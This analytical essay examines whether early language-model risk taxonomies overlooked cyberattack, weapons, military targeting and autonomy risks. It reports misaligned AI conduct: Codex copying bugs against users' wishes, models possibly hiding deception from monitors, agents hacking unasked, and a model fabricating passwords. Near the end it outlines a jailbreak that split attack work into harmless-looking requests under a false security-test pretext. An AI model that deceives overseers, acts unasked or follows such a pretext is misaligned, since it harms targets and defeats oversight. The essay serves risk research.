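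*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists to choose only the three areas of risk, out of 24, that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattack came first with 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Three years after the pause letter, these experts were clearly still worried about social harm as well as catastrophe, though the survey cannot show what they would have chosen without the letter.

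Some campaigners doubt that talk of extinction holds the public's attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that it has not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives.

There is much less evidence on funding and policy. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that Hoes and Gilardi weaken the claim for individuals, but notes that they leave open how institutions set agendas, fund research and choose what to regulate. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

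A few grants give a rough idea of what happened to research money. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, after the pause letter. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. Ford therefore gave both of these critics of present harms more money per year after extinction became a public subject. But these are only two recipients, and interest in every aspect of AI was growing, so their share of the total could have fallen while their income rose.

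The record on how policymakers divide their time is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. A few days later the British government held its AI Safety Summit, where three of the four discussions of risk concerned subjects linked to catastrophe and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to the social harms. The summit's time was fixed, but over a longer period policymakers can take up more subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor count 700 AI-related bills in American state legislatures in 2024 alone.

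Policymakers who accepted the warning about distraction did not always treat cyberattack as speculative. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract from more immediate issues. The committee included cyberattack among its near-term security risks, along with terrorist content and disinformation. Someone can therefore accept the whole case against apocalyptic talk and still want a harm taxonomy to cover malware in some detail.

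The two concerns may support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing systems could make other existential risks worse. If so, people worried about extinction would have a reason to work on present harms. The paper proposes this mechanism but doesn't estimate how large the effect would be.

Space in the taxonomies was scarce. When Weidinger and colleagues shortened theirs for a conference in 2022, the documented harms displaced the speculative ones.

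## The case that the dangers were foreseeable

By June 2022, when the conference version of the DeepMind taxonomy appeared with a shorter entry on cyberattack, OpenAI's researchers had already tested whether a language model could write malicious code and find security flaws. The model did both badly, but the researchers expected later models to do better. Critics of the early lists can use this and other published work to argue that the short entries were a mistake given what was known at the time.

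To be fair, the argument must rely on what the writers could have read. It therefore applies more strongly to the conference version and to the taxonomy Shelby and colleagues published in October 2022 than to "Stochastic Parrots", which came out in March 2021, before most of this work.

### A forecast for the five years from 2018

The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which brought together specialists in AI safety, computer security, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Their fields were much closer to weapons and cyberattack than those DeepMind's researchers drew on. Brundage and colleagues considered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, so their forecast ran until early 2023.

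The main argument concerns how much work an attack takes. Attackers usually have to choose between reaching many people and deceiving each one well. Ordinary phishing sends the same crude message to everyone. "Spear phishing" tailors a message to one victim and works better, but someone has to research that person's job, friends and interests. If software could do the research and the writing, an attacker could send tailored messages to thousands of people. More criminals could carry out such attacks, and it would make sense to target people who had not been worth the effort before.

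Brundage and colleagues apply the same reasoning to finding software flaws, which also depends on scarce skilled labour. In one of their invented scenarios, criminals use neural networks to find flaws in phones and household devices, and tens of millions of people pay €300 each to recover their data. Experiments offered some support. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a system that wrote tailored tweets, and many recipients clicked on links that could have been malicious. Another group had trained software to alter malware so that antivirus programs would miss it.

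The report identified no publicly documented attack that used AI, but it still recommended preparing for one. It said that uncertainty and disagreement among experts "should not paralyse us from taking precautionary action today". It suggested studying several measures, including "central access", in which customers use a model through its provider without receiving the technical details. OpenAI released GPT-3 in much this way two years later.

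Some of the report's expectations were too early. In a survey it cites, 62% of respondents at Black Hat, a computer security conference, thought attackers would use AI within 12 months. When OpenAI's researchers looked for misuse of language models in 2020, they still found no successful deployments.

### What OpenAI found when it tested Codex

The critics' most useful evidence comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Codex. It includes a hazard analysis, a safety-engineering method that lists what could go wrong with a system and how severe each failure would be. The DeepMind entry took its forecast about polymorphic malware from this paper, but the paper also reports several tests.

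Chen and colleagues asked Codex for malicious code. It struggled to write input that tricks a database into running an attacker's commands, but it easily wrote a program that encrypts every file in a folder. Such a program is harmless by itself but could form part of a larger attack. They also compared Codex with basic scanning tools, which check code for security flaws using fixed rules, and found no case in which Codex did better. These tools tend to miss flaws that depend on what a program is for, such as a page that shows private records to the wrong user. The researchers expected "sufficiently capable models" to excel at finding such flaws.

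Another test concerned malicious software packages that attackers publish under misspelled names of popular packages. Codex rarely suggested a malicious package unprompted, but it could complete the misspelled name of one if a programmer began typing it. The researchers also monitored online forums and consulted threat analysts, as OpenAI had done for GPT-3. They saw enthusiasm for automating programming but no mention of using language models to develop malware.

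"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" (2021) concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". It said that limiting access and monitoring for abuse could manage the threat in the near term but might not keep up as models improved.

These results support a short entry as well as a longer one, since Codex gave attackers little help in 2021. But the DeepMind entry left out the tests, which offered a simple way to tell when the situation had changed. One more sentence could have recommended reassessing the risk once a model found flaws that ordinary scanners missed.

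Chen and colleagues also tested for misalignment, which is closer to autonomy risk. They called a model misaligned if it produces one thing when the user would prefer another, even though it can produce what the user wants and can tell which of the two the user wants. They wrote solutions with subtle bugs for 30 programming problems. They then gave Codex 158 new problems, each preceded by three examples of either correct or buggy code, and measured how often its code worked.

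Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Codex had probably learned to match the style of the text it was given, so it followed bad code with more bad code even when it could have done better. Chen and colleagues did not expect this to cause significant harm in existing models, but thought the problem would probably get worse as models became more capable. They warned that a highly capable model trained to win users' approval might write code that looked good on careful inspection but did something harmful.

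The Codex test showed that by July 2021 researchers could measure a language model acting against its user's wishes, and that the measured problem was larger in larger models. The model copied bugs, which is far from escaping human control. But the DeepMind taxonomy counted a chatbot's answer to a fictitious patient as an observed risk of medical harm, and by that standard misalignment in Codex was an observed risk too.

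### Grading severity and probability separately

In July 2022, a year after the Codex paper, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues explained OpenAI's method in full in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. This was a month too late for the conference version of the DeepMind taxonomy to use, but the general approach was much older. They took their probability grades from a 2012 US military safety standard, and OpenAI had already written in the Codex paper that it considered the severity, probability and distribution of harms.

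Khlaaf and colleagues' hazard analysis begins by testing what the model can do, because nobody can judge how likely a misuse is without knowing whether the model is capable of it. The next step is to list the hazards and grade each for severity and probability. The researchers rewrote the usual severity grades to include harms specific to language models.

| Severity grade | What it covers |
|---|---|
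| 1, catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, irreversible damage to the environment |
| 2, critical | Permanent partial disability; manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; serious errors that affect many people |
| 3, major | Injury or serious error that affects a few people |
| 4, minor | Injury or error with no long-term harm |

Probability is graded A (frequent), B (probable), C (occasional), D (remote) or E (improbable). A second table assigns a decision to each pair of grades. For example, 1C and 2B are unacceptable, and the team must stop and fix the problem at once. 1D needs a decision from senior management, and 1E is acceptable after a review.

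"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" includes an example in which a hostile state or political group describes an aerospace or weapons system and Codex writes some of the software for it. The paper grades this 1E, with 1 for severity because it could lead to deaths, and E for likelihood because Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks. It also mentions that a more advanced model might help people without training build nuclear or defence technology. It gives a grade of 2B to both biased code, such as a program that assumes there are only two genders, and buggy code that leaves a program's users open to attack.

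A method designed to account for severity still treated bias as more urgent than weapons, as the early lists did. This counts against the view of critics that a proper safety analysis would have reversed the order. It also suggests that a taxonomy could emphasize bias heavily in 2021 without neglecting severity.

The method differs from the DeepMind labels in how it treats hazards as models improve. The weapons hazard stays on the list at the highest severity, with an instruction to keep testing the model. If tests showed that its likelihood had risen from "improbable" to "remote", senior managers would have to decide whether to accept it. If its likelihood rose to "occasional", the hazard would be as unacceptable as the biased code. Either change could be made before anyone built a weapon. The DeepMind taxonomy did not grade severity, so readers could not see which anticipated risks would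 matter most if they became more likely.

Khlaaf and colleagues write in a footnote that the DeepMind taxonomy derived its risks of code generation from their earlier work in the Codex paper. Weidinger and colleagues therefore had a hazard analysis to draw on, but they kept a forecast from it and left out its consideration of severity.

### Warnings about machine learning in general

In September 2021, between the Codex paper and the first DeepMind taxonomy, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out a research agenda that emphasized rare, extreme events. Its four authors came from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI. One of them, Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2018 report on malicious uses.

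Hendrycks and colleagues argued, in part, that developers often don't know what a model can do. Larger versions of GPT-3 could do arithmetic, although nobody had trained them specifically for it. After the release of another model, which links images and text, users discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request greatly improved the pictures it helped to produce. A list of risks based on a model's known abilities may therefore be out of date when it appears. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that large research groups scan their models for hazardous abilities nobody had yet observed, and warned that future models might readily provide instructions for building bombs.

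In the June 2022 revision of the paper, they also write that people may eventually use machine learning to help research new weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model adapted for hacking could sharply reduce the specialised skill needed, and the targets might include power grids. They call the severity of this risk "speculative", but add that neural networks were quickly learning to write code and interact with the outside world, while very little research applied deep learning to computer security.

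On autonomous AI, they share Kenton and colleagues' warning that a model rewarded for human approval might learn to deceive people. They add that a model that could also plan might hide the deception from anyone monitoring it. As a precedent, they cite an experiment with digital organisms, simple programs that reproduce and evolve. Some evolved to "play dead" while they were being monitored and behaved differently afterwards.

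Hendrycks and colleagues argue on practical grounds against waiting for evidence of harm, citing a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The internet's designers, for example, did not plan for security, and decades of repairs have not made up for that. Aviation regulators often tighten the rules after a crash, which can prevent later crashes but comes too late for the people harmed in that one.

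In March 2022, Urbina and colleagues reported that software for designing medicines could also be made to propose highly toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. This was the best-known warning about chemical weapons from this period, but it did not involve a language model. The software could not chat with a novice or explain a laboratory procedure, and proposing a molecule is different from making one. Still, the result showed that AI could be relevant to chemical weapons, three months before the conference version of the DeepMind taxonomy appeared without mentioning them.

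### Why a record of past harm ranks rare disasters low

These warnings matter more if past harm is a poor guide to future harm. An invented example shows when it is. Suppose that one danger causes a loss of 1,000 every year. Another has a 1% chance each year of causing a loss of 1,000,000 and otherwise does nothing. Multiplying the size of a loss by its probability gives the expected loss, the average over a very long period:

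0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

On average, the rare danger causes ten times as much loss as the certain one. But someone who keeps a record for ten years has about a 90% chance (0.99 to the tenth power) of never seeing it. In that case, the record will show a total loss of 10,000 from the certain danger and nothing from the rare one. If a list allots space by past observation, the rare danger will come last until the year it happens.

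By June 2022, outside developers had been able to build on GPT-3 for only two years. If misuse of language models had carried a 1% yearly chance of disaster, there would have been a 98% chance of no disaster in those two years.

The result depends entirely on the yearly chance of the large loss. The two dangers are equal when that chance is 1,000 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.1%.

| Yearly chance of losing 1,000,000 | Expected yearly loss | Compared with a certain loss of 1,000 |
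|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | Ten times as large |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Equal |
| 0.05% | 500 | Half as large |

Defenders of the early lists can reply that nobody in 2021 could have said which row applied, because there was no series of past disasters to count and the models were changing every year. Khlaaf and colleagues, who were trying to measure risk, acknowledge that they could not always quantify the probability. If reasonable guesses ran from 0.05% to 1%, the rare danger might be anywhere from half to ten times as important as the certain one. A taxonomy that ranked its entries by such a calculation would have looked more precise than it was.

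Someone who cannot tell whether the rare danger's probability is above or below 0.1% doesn't know which danger is worse. That uncertainty is a good reason not to rank the dangers by expected loss, but it doesn't justify ranking the rare one low. Weidinger and colleagues never said that malware mattered less than stereotypes. Still, the conference version of their paper gave anticipated risks less detail, so a lack of evidence affected an entry much as a low ranking would have.

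Expected loss also leaves out who suffers. A loss that is certain to fall on the same group every year may deserve priority for reasons of justice, even if it is smaller than the expected loss from a disaster. Khlaaf and colleagues made a similar point about biased code when they considered who bore the harm as well as its severity and probability.

### What a small probability justifies

Even if the chance of disaster was very small, that might justify a short entry but not omitting the risk entirely. Baum (2024), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, makes this argument in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* about an extreme form of autonomy risk, in which AI systems catastrophically take control of the world. He agrees that exploited workers, misinformation, environmental damage and bias deserve attention, but writes that this "does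 not necessitate zero attention to takeover risk".

His paper appeared too late to count against the early lists, but it relies on a point that Ord and colleagues published in 2010. When experts consider a disaster practically impossible, the chance that they are wrong can be larger than the probability they give. Suppose they put the yearly chance of a disaster at zero. If there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something, and a 10% yearly chance of disaster in that case, the overall yearly chance is 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%. With the losses in the earlier example, that would be enough to make the rare danger as important as the certain one.

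Baum then examines the risk instead of assuming that it is large. From earlier theoretical work, he takes six abilities that might let an AI system take over: improving its own intelligence, planning strategically, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. A seventh characteristic is having dangerous goals. His simplified model multiplies two probabilities:

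R = P_T(C₁ … C₆) × P_K(C₇)

Baum divides the risk of a takeover catastrophe into two terms, one that depends on six abilities of the system and one that depends on its goals. He does not try to calculate the risk, because too little is known about either term. He compares the six abilities with what language models could do in mid-2024, when he wrote, and finds that the models fell well short. He recommends watching for changes in these characteristics and reserving more aggressive measures for when warning signs appear.

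By this reasoning, the early lists should have named the risk and described what would make it more serious, though they did not need to give it as much space as bias. The DeepMind taxonomy partly met that standard by referring readers to other work on loss of control, but it did not identify warning signs.

The argument needs a limit, because experts might be wrong about any imagined disaster and no list can include them all. A reasonable test is whether anyone has described how the harm could happen and whether the necessary abilities are improving. Cyberattack easily met both conditions in 2021. Codex could already write some components useful in an attack, and its developers had explained which abilities they expected to improve. Kenton and colleagues had described a route to loss of control, the persuaded guard, but there was much less evidence that models were close to managing this.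 There was neither a detailed account of how a language model would help with biological weapons nor a test of whether it could.

### Which warnings were about language models

Hindsight makes it easy to pick out the warnings that now look accurate and forget the others. The 2018 report also described a cleaning robot that carries a bomb into a ministry, and swarms of drones that hunt down particular people. The report said that its scenarios were not definitive forecasts, and a reader in 2021 could not have known which would prove relevant. Many of the warnings also concerned AI in general, so a team listing the harms of language models could reasonably have thought that they belonged elsewhere.

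| Source | Published | Kind of system | Cyberattack | Weapons | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | February 2018 | AI in general | Discussed at length | Drones and autonomous weapons; chemical and biological weapons mainly as a comparison | Accidents excluded |
| Chen and colleagues | July 2021 | A language model for code | Tested | Software for systems "with offensive capabilities", judged unlikely | Misalignment tested |
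| Hendrycks and colleagues | September 2021 | Machine learning in general, with GPT-3 as an example | Discussed as a future risk | New weapons and bombs, in a phrase each | Deception discussed as a future risk |
| Urbina and colleagues | March 2022 | Software that designs molecules | None | Toxic molecules | None |
| Khlaaf and colleagues | July 2022 | Language models for code | Insecure and malicious code | Weapons software graded 1E | Misaligned code |

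The hindsight objection is weak for cyberattack. The Codex paper was about a language model and reported tests of the relevant abilities, and Weidinger and colleagues had read it. They can't be blamed for failing to predict how quickly models would improve, but by June 2022 the tests had been public for eleven months, and the conference version of their taxonomy shortened the entry without using them. Shelby and colleagues had four more months and cited both the DeepMind taxonomy and the 2018 report, though their review covered every kind of algorithm, so they had less reason to look closely at code.

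"Stochastic Parrots" is easier to excuse. The 2018 report and the short misuse analysis in the GPT-3 paper were available when it was published in March 2021, but neither included a test of a language model's ability to attack computers.

Critics have a moderately strong case on autonomous AI. Kenton and colleagues had written about deceptive language agents, and the Codex tests had measured a mild form of misalignment, so the subject was not purely hypothetical. But the DeepMind taxonomy did direct readers to work on it. Critics can fairly say only that it should have included the misalignment found in Codex among its own risks.

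The case for foreseeability is weakest for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The 2018 report discussed them mainly to show how other fields handle research that can do both good and harm. Urbina and colleagues used a different kind of AI from the language models in the taxonomies. Kenton and colleagues mentioned instructions for making weapons in one sentence, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for bombs. Neither group tested whether a model could provide useful instructions. On this evidence, a careful writer in 2021 could have added a line about these weapons to the DeepMind entry on information hazards, but would have had almost nothing more to say.

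## The case that the missing weapons risk was military use

One complaint about the early lists is that they overlooked states. The same complaint is made about critics who fault the lists for omitting chemical and biological weapons, since these critics usually have in mind a terrorist who asks a model for instructions. Armed forces already have weapons, and by 2026 the US military had put language models into the software that helps it choose targets.

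### From nerve agents to target lists

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker give the fullest version of this argument in *Mind the Gap* (2024). Heidy Khlaaf was earlier the first author of the hazard analysis of OpenAI's code models. The three write that debate about dangerous uses of foundation models has concentrated on CBRN weapons and neglected military intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). They consider these the uses with the most evidence of real deployment, and civilians' lives depend on them.

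They argue first that fear of CBRN weapons led governments to watch for very large models. President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Almost no model of 2024 reached that threshold, so the order in effect exempted the models that armed forces were already using. A targeting tool doesn't need to be large, since a narrow model built for one military task may do that task better than a large one.

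Khlaaf and colleagues are also concerned that foundation models learn partly from personal data, which developers have scraped from the web or bought from data brokers. Intelligence services can find people using the same details that help advertisers reach them. The paper points out that attackers can extract training data just by questioning a model, and that trying to make a model "unlearn" a person's data can let attackers reconstruct it. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets and separating military AI from commercial models.

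They also expect targeting errors. Their precedent is Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems used in Gaza that made error-prone predictions from personal data and contributed to a large civilian death toll. They acknowledge that none of these is a foundation model. For foundation models, they cite a contractor that advertises automatic targeting reports based on public sources, which an enemy can fill with false information. They also cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often chose to escalate a conflict.

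The argument about errors is more convincing than the one about personal data. Khlaaf and colleagues cite no case in which an army found a target through details that a model had memorised. Their nearest example is a pair of smart glasses that identified strangers, but the language model involved only read web pages that a face-recognition service had found. A state with satellites and intercepted phone calls also has better sources than the data a chatbot has memorised, though an enemy without them might gain more from it.

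They called the CBRN risk "hypothetical", but their main complaint doesn't depend on whether it is, because a policy could be right about pathogens and still neglect military targeting.

### The state as enemy and as customer

Khlaaf and colleagues criticise the policy debate of their own time and don't mention the early lists. Those lists hardly mentioned CBRN weapons, so they can't have concentrated too much on them. The criticism that the debate neglects armed forces might apply to the lists, though.

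The early texts mention code for autonomous weapons, secret military strategies, weapons that fire by mistake and "weapons of war", but none describes soldiers using a language model to sort intelligence or propose targets.

Two other passages come closer to military use, though neither mentions soldiers. The DeepMind entry on surveillance warned that language models could make it cheaper to sift through large collections of data about people, which is what much military intelligence work involves. In the "Stochastic Parrots" example, police arrested a civilian over a greeting that a machine had mistranslated.

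Writers concerned with catastrophe considered more than rogue individuals. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI discussed drones and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's hazard analysis described a scenario in which a hostile state uses Codex to write weapons software. But the state in that scenario is an enemy misusing someone else's product. Neither the scenario nor the heading "malicious uses" fits a defence ministry that buys a model under contract and intends to hit lawful targets.

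Military customers were foreseeable. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. DeepMind had the same parent company as Google, and some of Shelby's co-authors worked at Google, so both groups had reason to know about the dispute. However, Maven analysed drone video at the time, and the DeepMind taxonomy excluded models that combine language with vision. The controversy would have justified a sentence about military customers, but not a detailed account of how language models might be used in targeting.

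### Maven and Claude

The data company Palantir took over from Google and built the Maven Smart System, now the Pentagon's main software for intelligence and targeting. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box. The user can select a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by distance, time and fuel, order the strike and watch the result.

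The gain in speed is large. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets.

Language models are a later addition to Maven. They let analysts question the system in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. Anthropic's model, Claude, reached classified networks through Palantir under a partnership announced in November 2024. CSIS writes that Anthropic had supplied Maven's language-model functions up to the time of its analysis.

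Accounts differ on what Claude did in the war. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Washington Post report that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together and does not itself recommend targets. The New York Times (2026) also reported that Claude "does not directly create targets", but said it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

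These reports are partly compatible, because a system can recommend targets even if the language model inside it only summarises documents. But a summary can influence a targeting decision, especially if it leaves out a crucial sentence.

Claude may no longer be the only such model in Maven. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported that a Pentagon official told a court in June 2026 that a version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was deployed there for missions "including targeting". In the quoted statements, the official does not connect Grok with any particular strike.

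### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media have given a higher figure. A UN fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime, according to the Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

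By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. What the public knows about the cause comes mostly from officials who spoke to journalists without giving their names. They describe a series of failures:

1. The school stood on land that had belonged to a neighbouring military base. Someone fenced it off between 2013 and 2016, but US military records still listed it as part of the base.
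2. An analyst flagged the change in 2019. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which cites the Los Angeles Times, investigators found that others had missed the note and that the military's systems did not communicate with each other.
3. Alerts in the targeting software told staff to check old intelligence again. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites CNN's sources, who said that staff ignored these warnings for "expediency".
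4. Maven included the site among those it recommended for the first day, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) takes this from a Bloomberg investigation.
5. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts.

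In an earlier report, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) put the blame entirely on people. He wrote in March that analysts had probably placed the compound on a target list compiled over decades. His sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Bloomberg's investigation came six months later and drew on people involved in the internal review, so it deserves more weight on Maven's role. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because people left an error in the records and software then turned the bad record into a recommendation that others had little time to question.

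None of this establishes what a language model did. Maven was combining data before it had any language model, so the recommendation may have come from older parts of the system. Claude might have summarised or ranked the Minab record, or might never have processed it. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know either. A taxonomy written today could state as fact that armed forces use language models for targeting, but it could not cite Minab as a proven case of harm caused by one.

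Nor does Minab fit the worry about personal data. The reported cause was an outdated military record of a building.

### Whether the law of war is enough

A list of model risks may reasonably leave war to specialists in the law of war. That law forbids attacks on civilian objects whatever tools the attacker uses, and the UN mission could reach its finding without knowing what role software had played. Weidinger and colleagues also excluded risks that depend on specific applications, and targeting is such an application.

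This reply would be stronger if the DeepMind taxonomy had applied the exclusion consistently. State surveillance is also a specific application with its own body of law, yet the taxonomy has an entry for it. Moreover, the law of war mainly addresses states and their forces, while the taxonomy was meant to help companies that build models. Those companies decide whether to sell to armed forces, and on what terms.

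Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much contract terms can matter. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. The bans resemble two of the malicious uses in the 2021 DeepMind taxonomy, surveillance and code for autonomous weapons. Neither ban covers a strike that a person approves. Amodei told Bloomberg that the use of Claude had not broken Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

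Legal review may not be independent of the software either. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to help evaluate whether its targeting is legal.

### The person who approves the strike

The other common reply is that people choose the targets, so the harm comes from their decisions and not from the model. Pentagon policy requires a person to choose, and the retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab. Amnesty International USA accused Amodei of using this argument to shift blame to an unnamed human.

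The reply would be more convincing if the reviewers had enough time. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though this overstates the pressure because many people work at once and planners choose fixed targets in advance. Albergotti reports that reviewers would normally check such targets again in the last day or two before a strike. But they rely on the same records, so they will miss a new playground if the file is outdated.

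O'Connor quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, who thinks whether anyone checks the result matters more than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that only copies current military tasks can produce such errors faster. He adds that armed forces rarely ask for software features that would prevent civilian harm. By this account, AI could also have helped at Minab, for example by comparing old and new satellite images.

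The early lists give little support to the idea that a harm falls outside their scope if a human made the decision. "Stochastic Parrots" used the arrest as an example even though a police officer decided to make it. The DeepMind taxonomy even had a heading for relying too much on a system, although it mainly concerned chatbots that seem human, unlike a yellow box on a map.

### Harms that come before the model runs

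Weidinger and colleagues also limited the 2021 report to risks from operating language models. They left out harms from producing them, including the working conditions of people who label data and the supply chains behind the hardware.

The criticism about military use only partly applies here, because Weidinger and colleagues named these harms and explained why they left them out, but never mentioned military customers. Studying wages or mining also requires different methods from testing a model's output, so a separate literature makes sense.

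In other respects this exclusion is harder to defend. It conflicts with a preference for observed harms, and developers have more influence over their contractors' pay than over an army's choice of targets. The taxonomy also covered worse jobs caused by automation, yet it had no entry for the people whose work produces a model.

The boundary between producing and operating a model is also not entirely clear, because a flaw planted during training might do no harm until an army uses the model. Khlaaf and colleagues warn that someone who labels data or rates a model's answers could deliberately plant such a flaw. Military and other safety-critical systems normally require traceability, a record of every component and step in their development, but commercial developers often cannot say who did this work or where the data came from.

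## What had happened by late 2026

By December 2026, criminals and state-linked groups had used language models to break into computer networks, and AI agents had hacked outside organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The evidence on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons came mainly from trials.

The two versions of the DeepMind taxonomy have different standards for dating such changes. In the 2021 report, a risk stayed "anticipated" until someone showed it in the real world. The conference version required only evidence of the risk in a language model, which a good test can provide. The table applies both, using early, well-documented cases.

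| Risk | Evidence from a test | Documented outside a test |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps write malicious code | July 2021 | December 2022 |
| A model carries out most of an attack | February 2024 | September 2025 |
| A model helps someone plan a biological weapon | 2025 | No confirmed public case by the end of 2025 |
| An AI system takes a harmful action nobody directed | December 2024 | July 2025 |

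By the looser standard, malicious code was an observed risk before either version of the taxonomy appeared, because Codex had written a program that encrypts every file in a folder.

### Cyberattack

In January 2023 the security company Check Point reported that in the previous December, about a month after ChatGPT's public release, members of criminal forums had begun sharing tools they had made with it. One member shared a program for stealing files. Another posted an encryption tool and wrote that it was the first script he had ever created. Check Point thought the tools fairly basic, but OpenAI's researchers had found nothing comparable when they searched such forums in 2020 and 2021.

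OpenAI and Microsoft gave a detailed account of use by states in February 2024, when they closed accounts belonging to five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had translated technical papers, corrected code, researched companies and drafted phishing messages. Cyberattack was by then an observed risk, though its observed effect was small. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave the groups little they could not get from ordinary tools.

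In the same month, Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported that GPT-4, equipped with tools for using websites, had exploited 11 of 15 security flaws on test sites without human help. GPT-3.5 exploited one. About eighteen months later, criminals too were using models to carry out most of an attack, rather than just to assist with it. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one person had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms.

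Anthropic's report of November 2025 described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had directed Claude Code against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. The attackers split the work into small requests that each looked harmless, and told the model it was working for a security company on a defensive test. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. The model also made things up, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

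This account comes from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and some security specialists complained that it contained too little technical detail for others to check. Anthropic had a commercial interest in seeming both powerful and vigilant. But the report also embarrassed the company and described failures by the model that the company would have left out of a pure advertisement.

### The Zero Energy test

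The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures models' ability to carry out cyberattacks with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a small, weakly defended company, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

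The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the range's designers planted no route into the network, so a model had to find one they did not know about. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally make them refuse such work.

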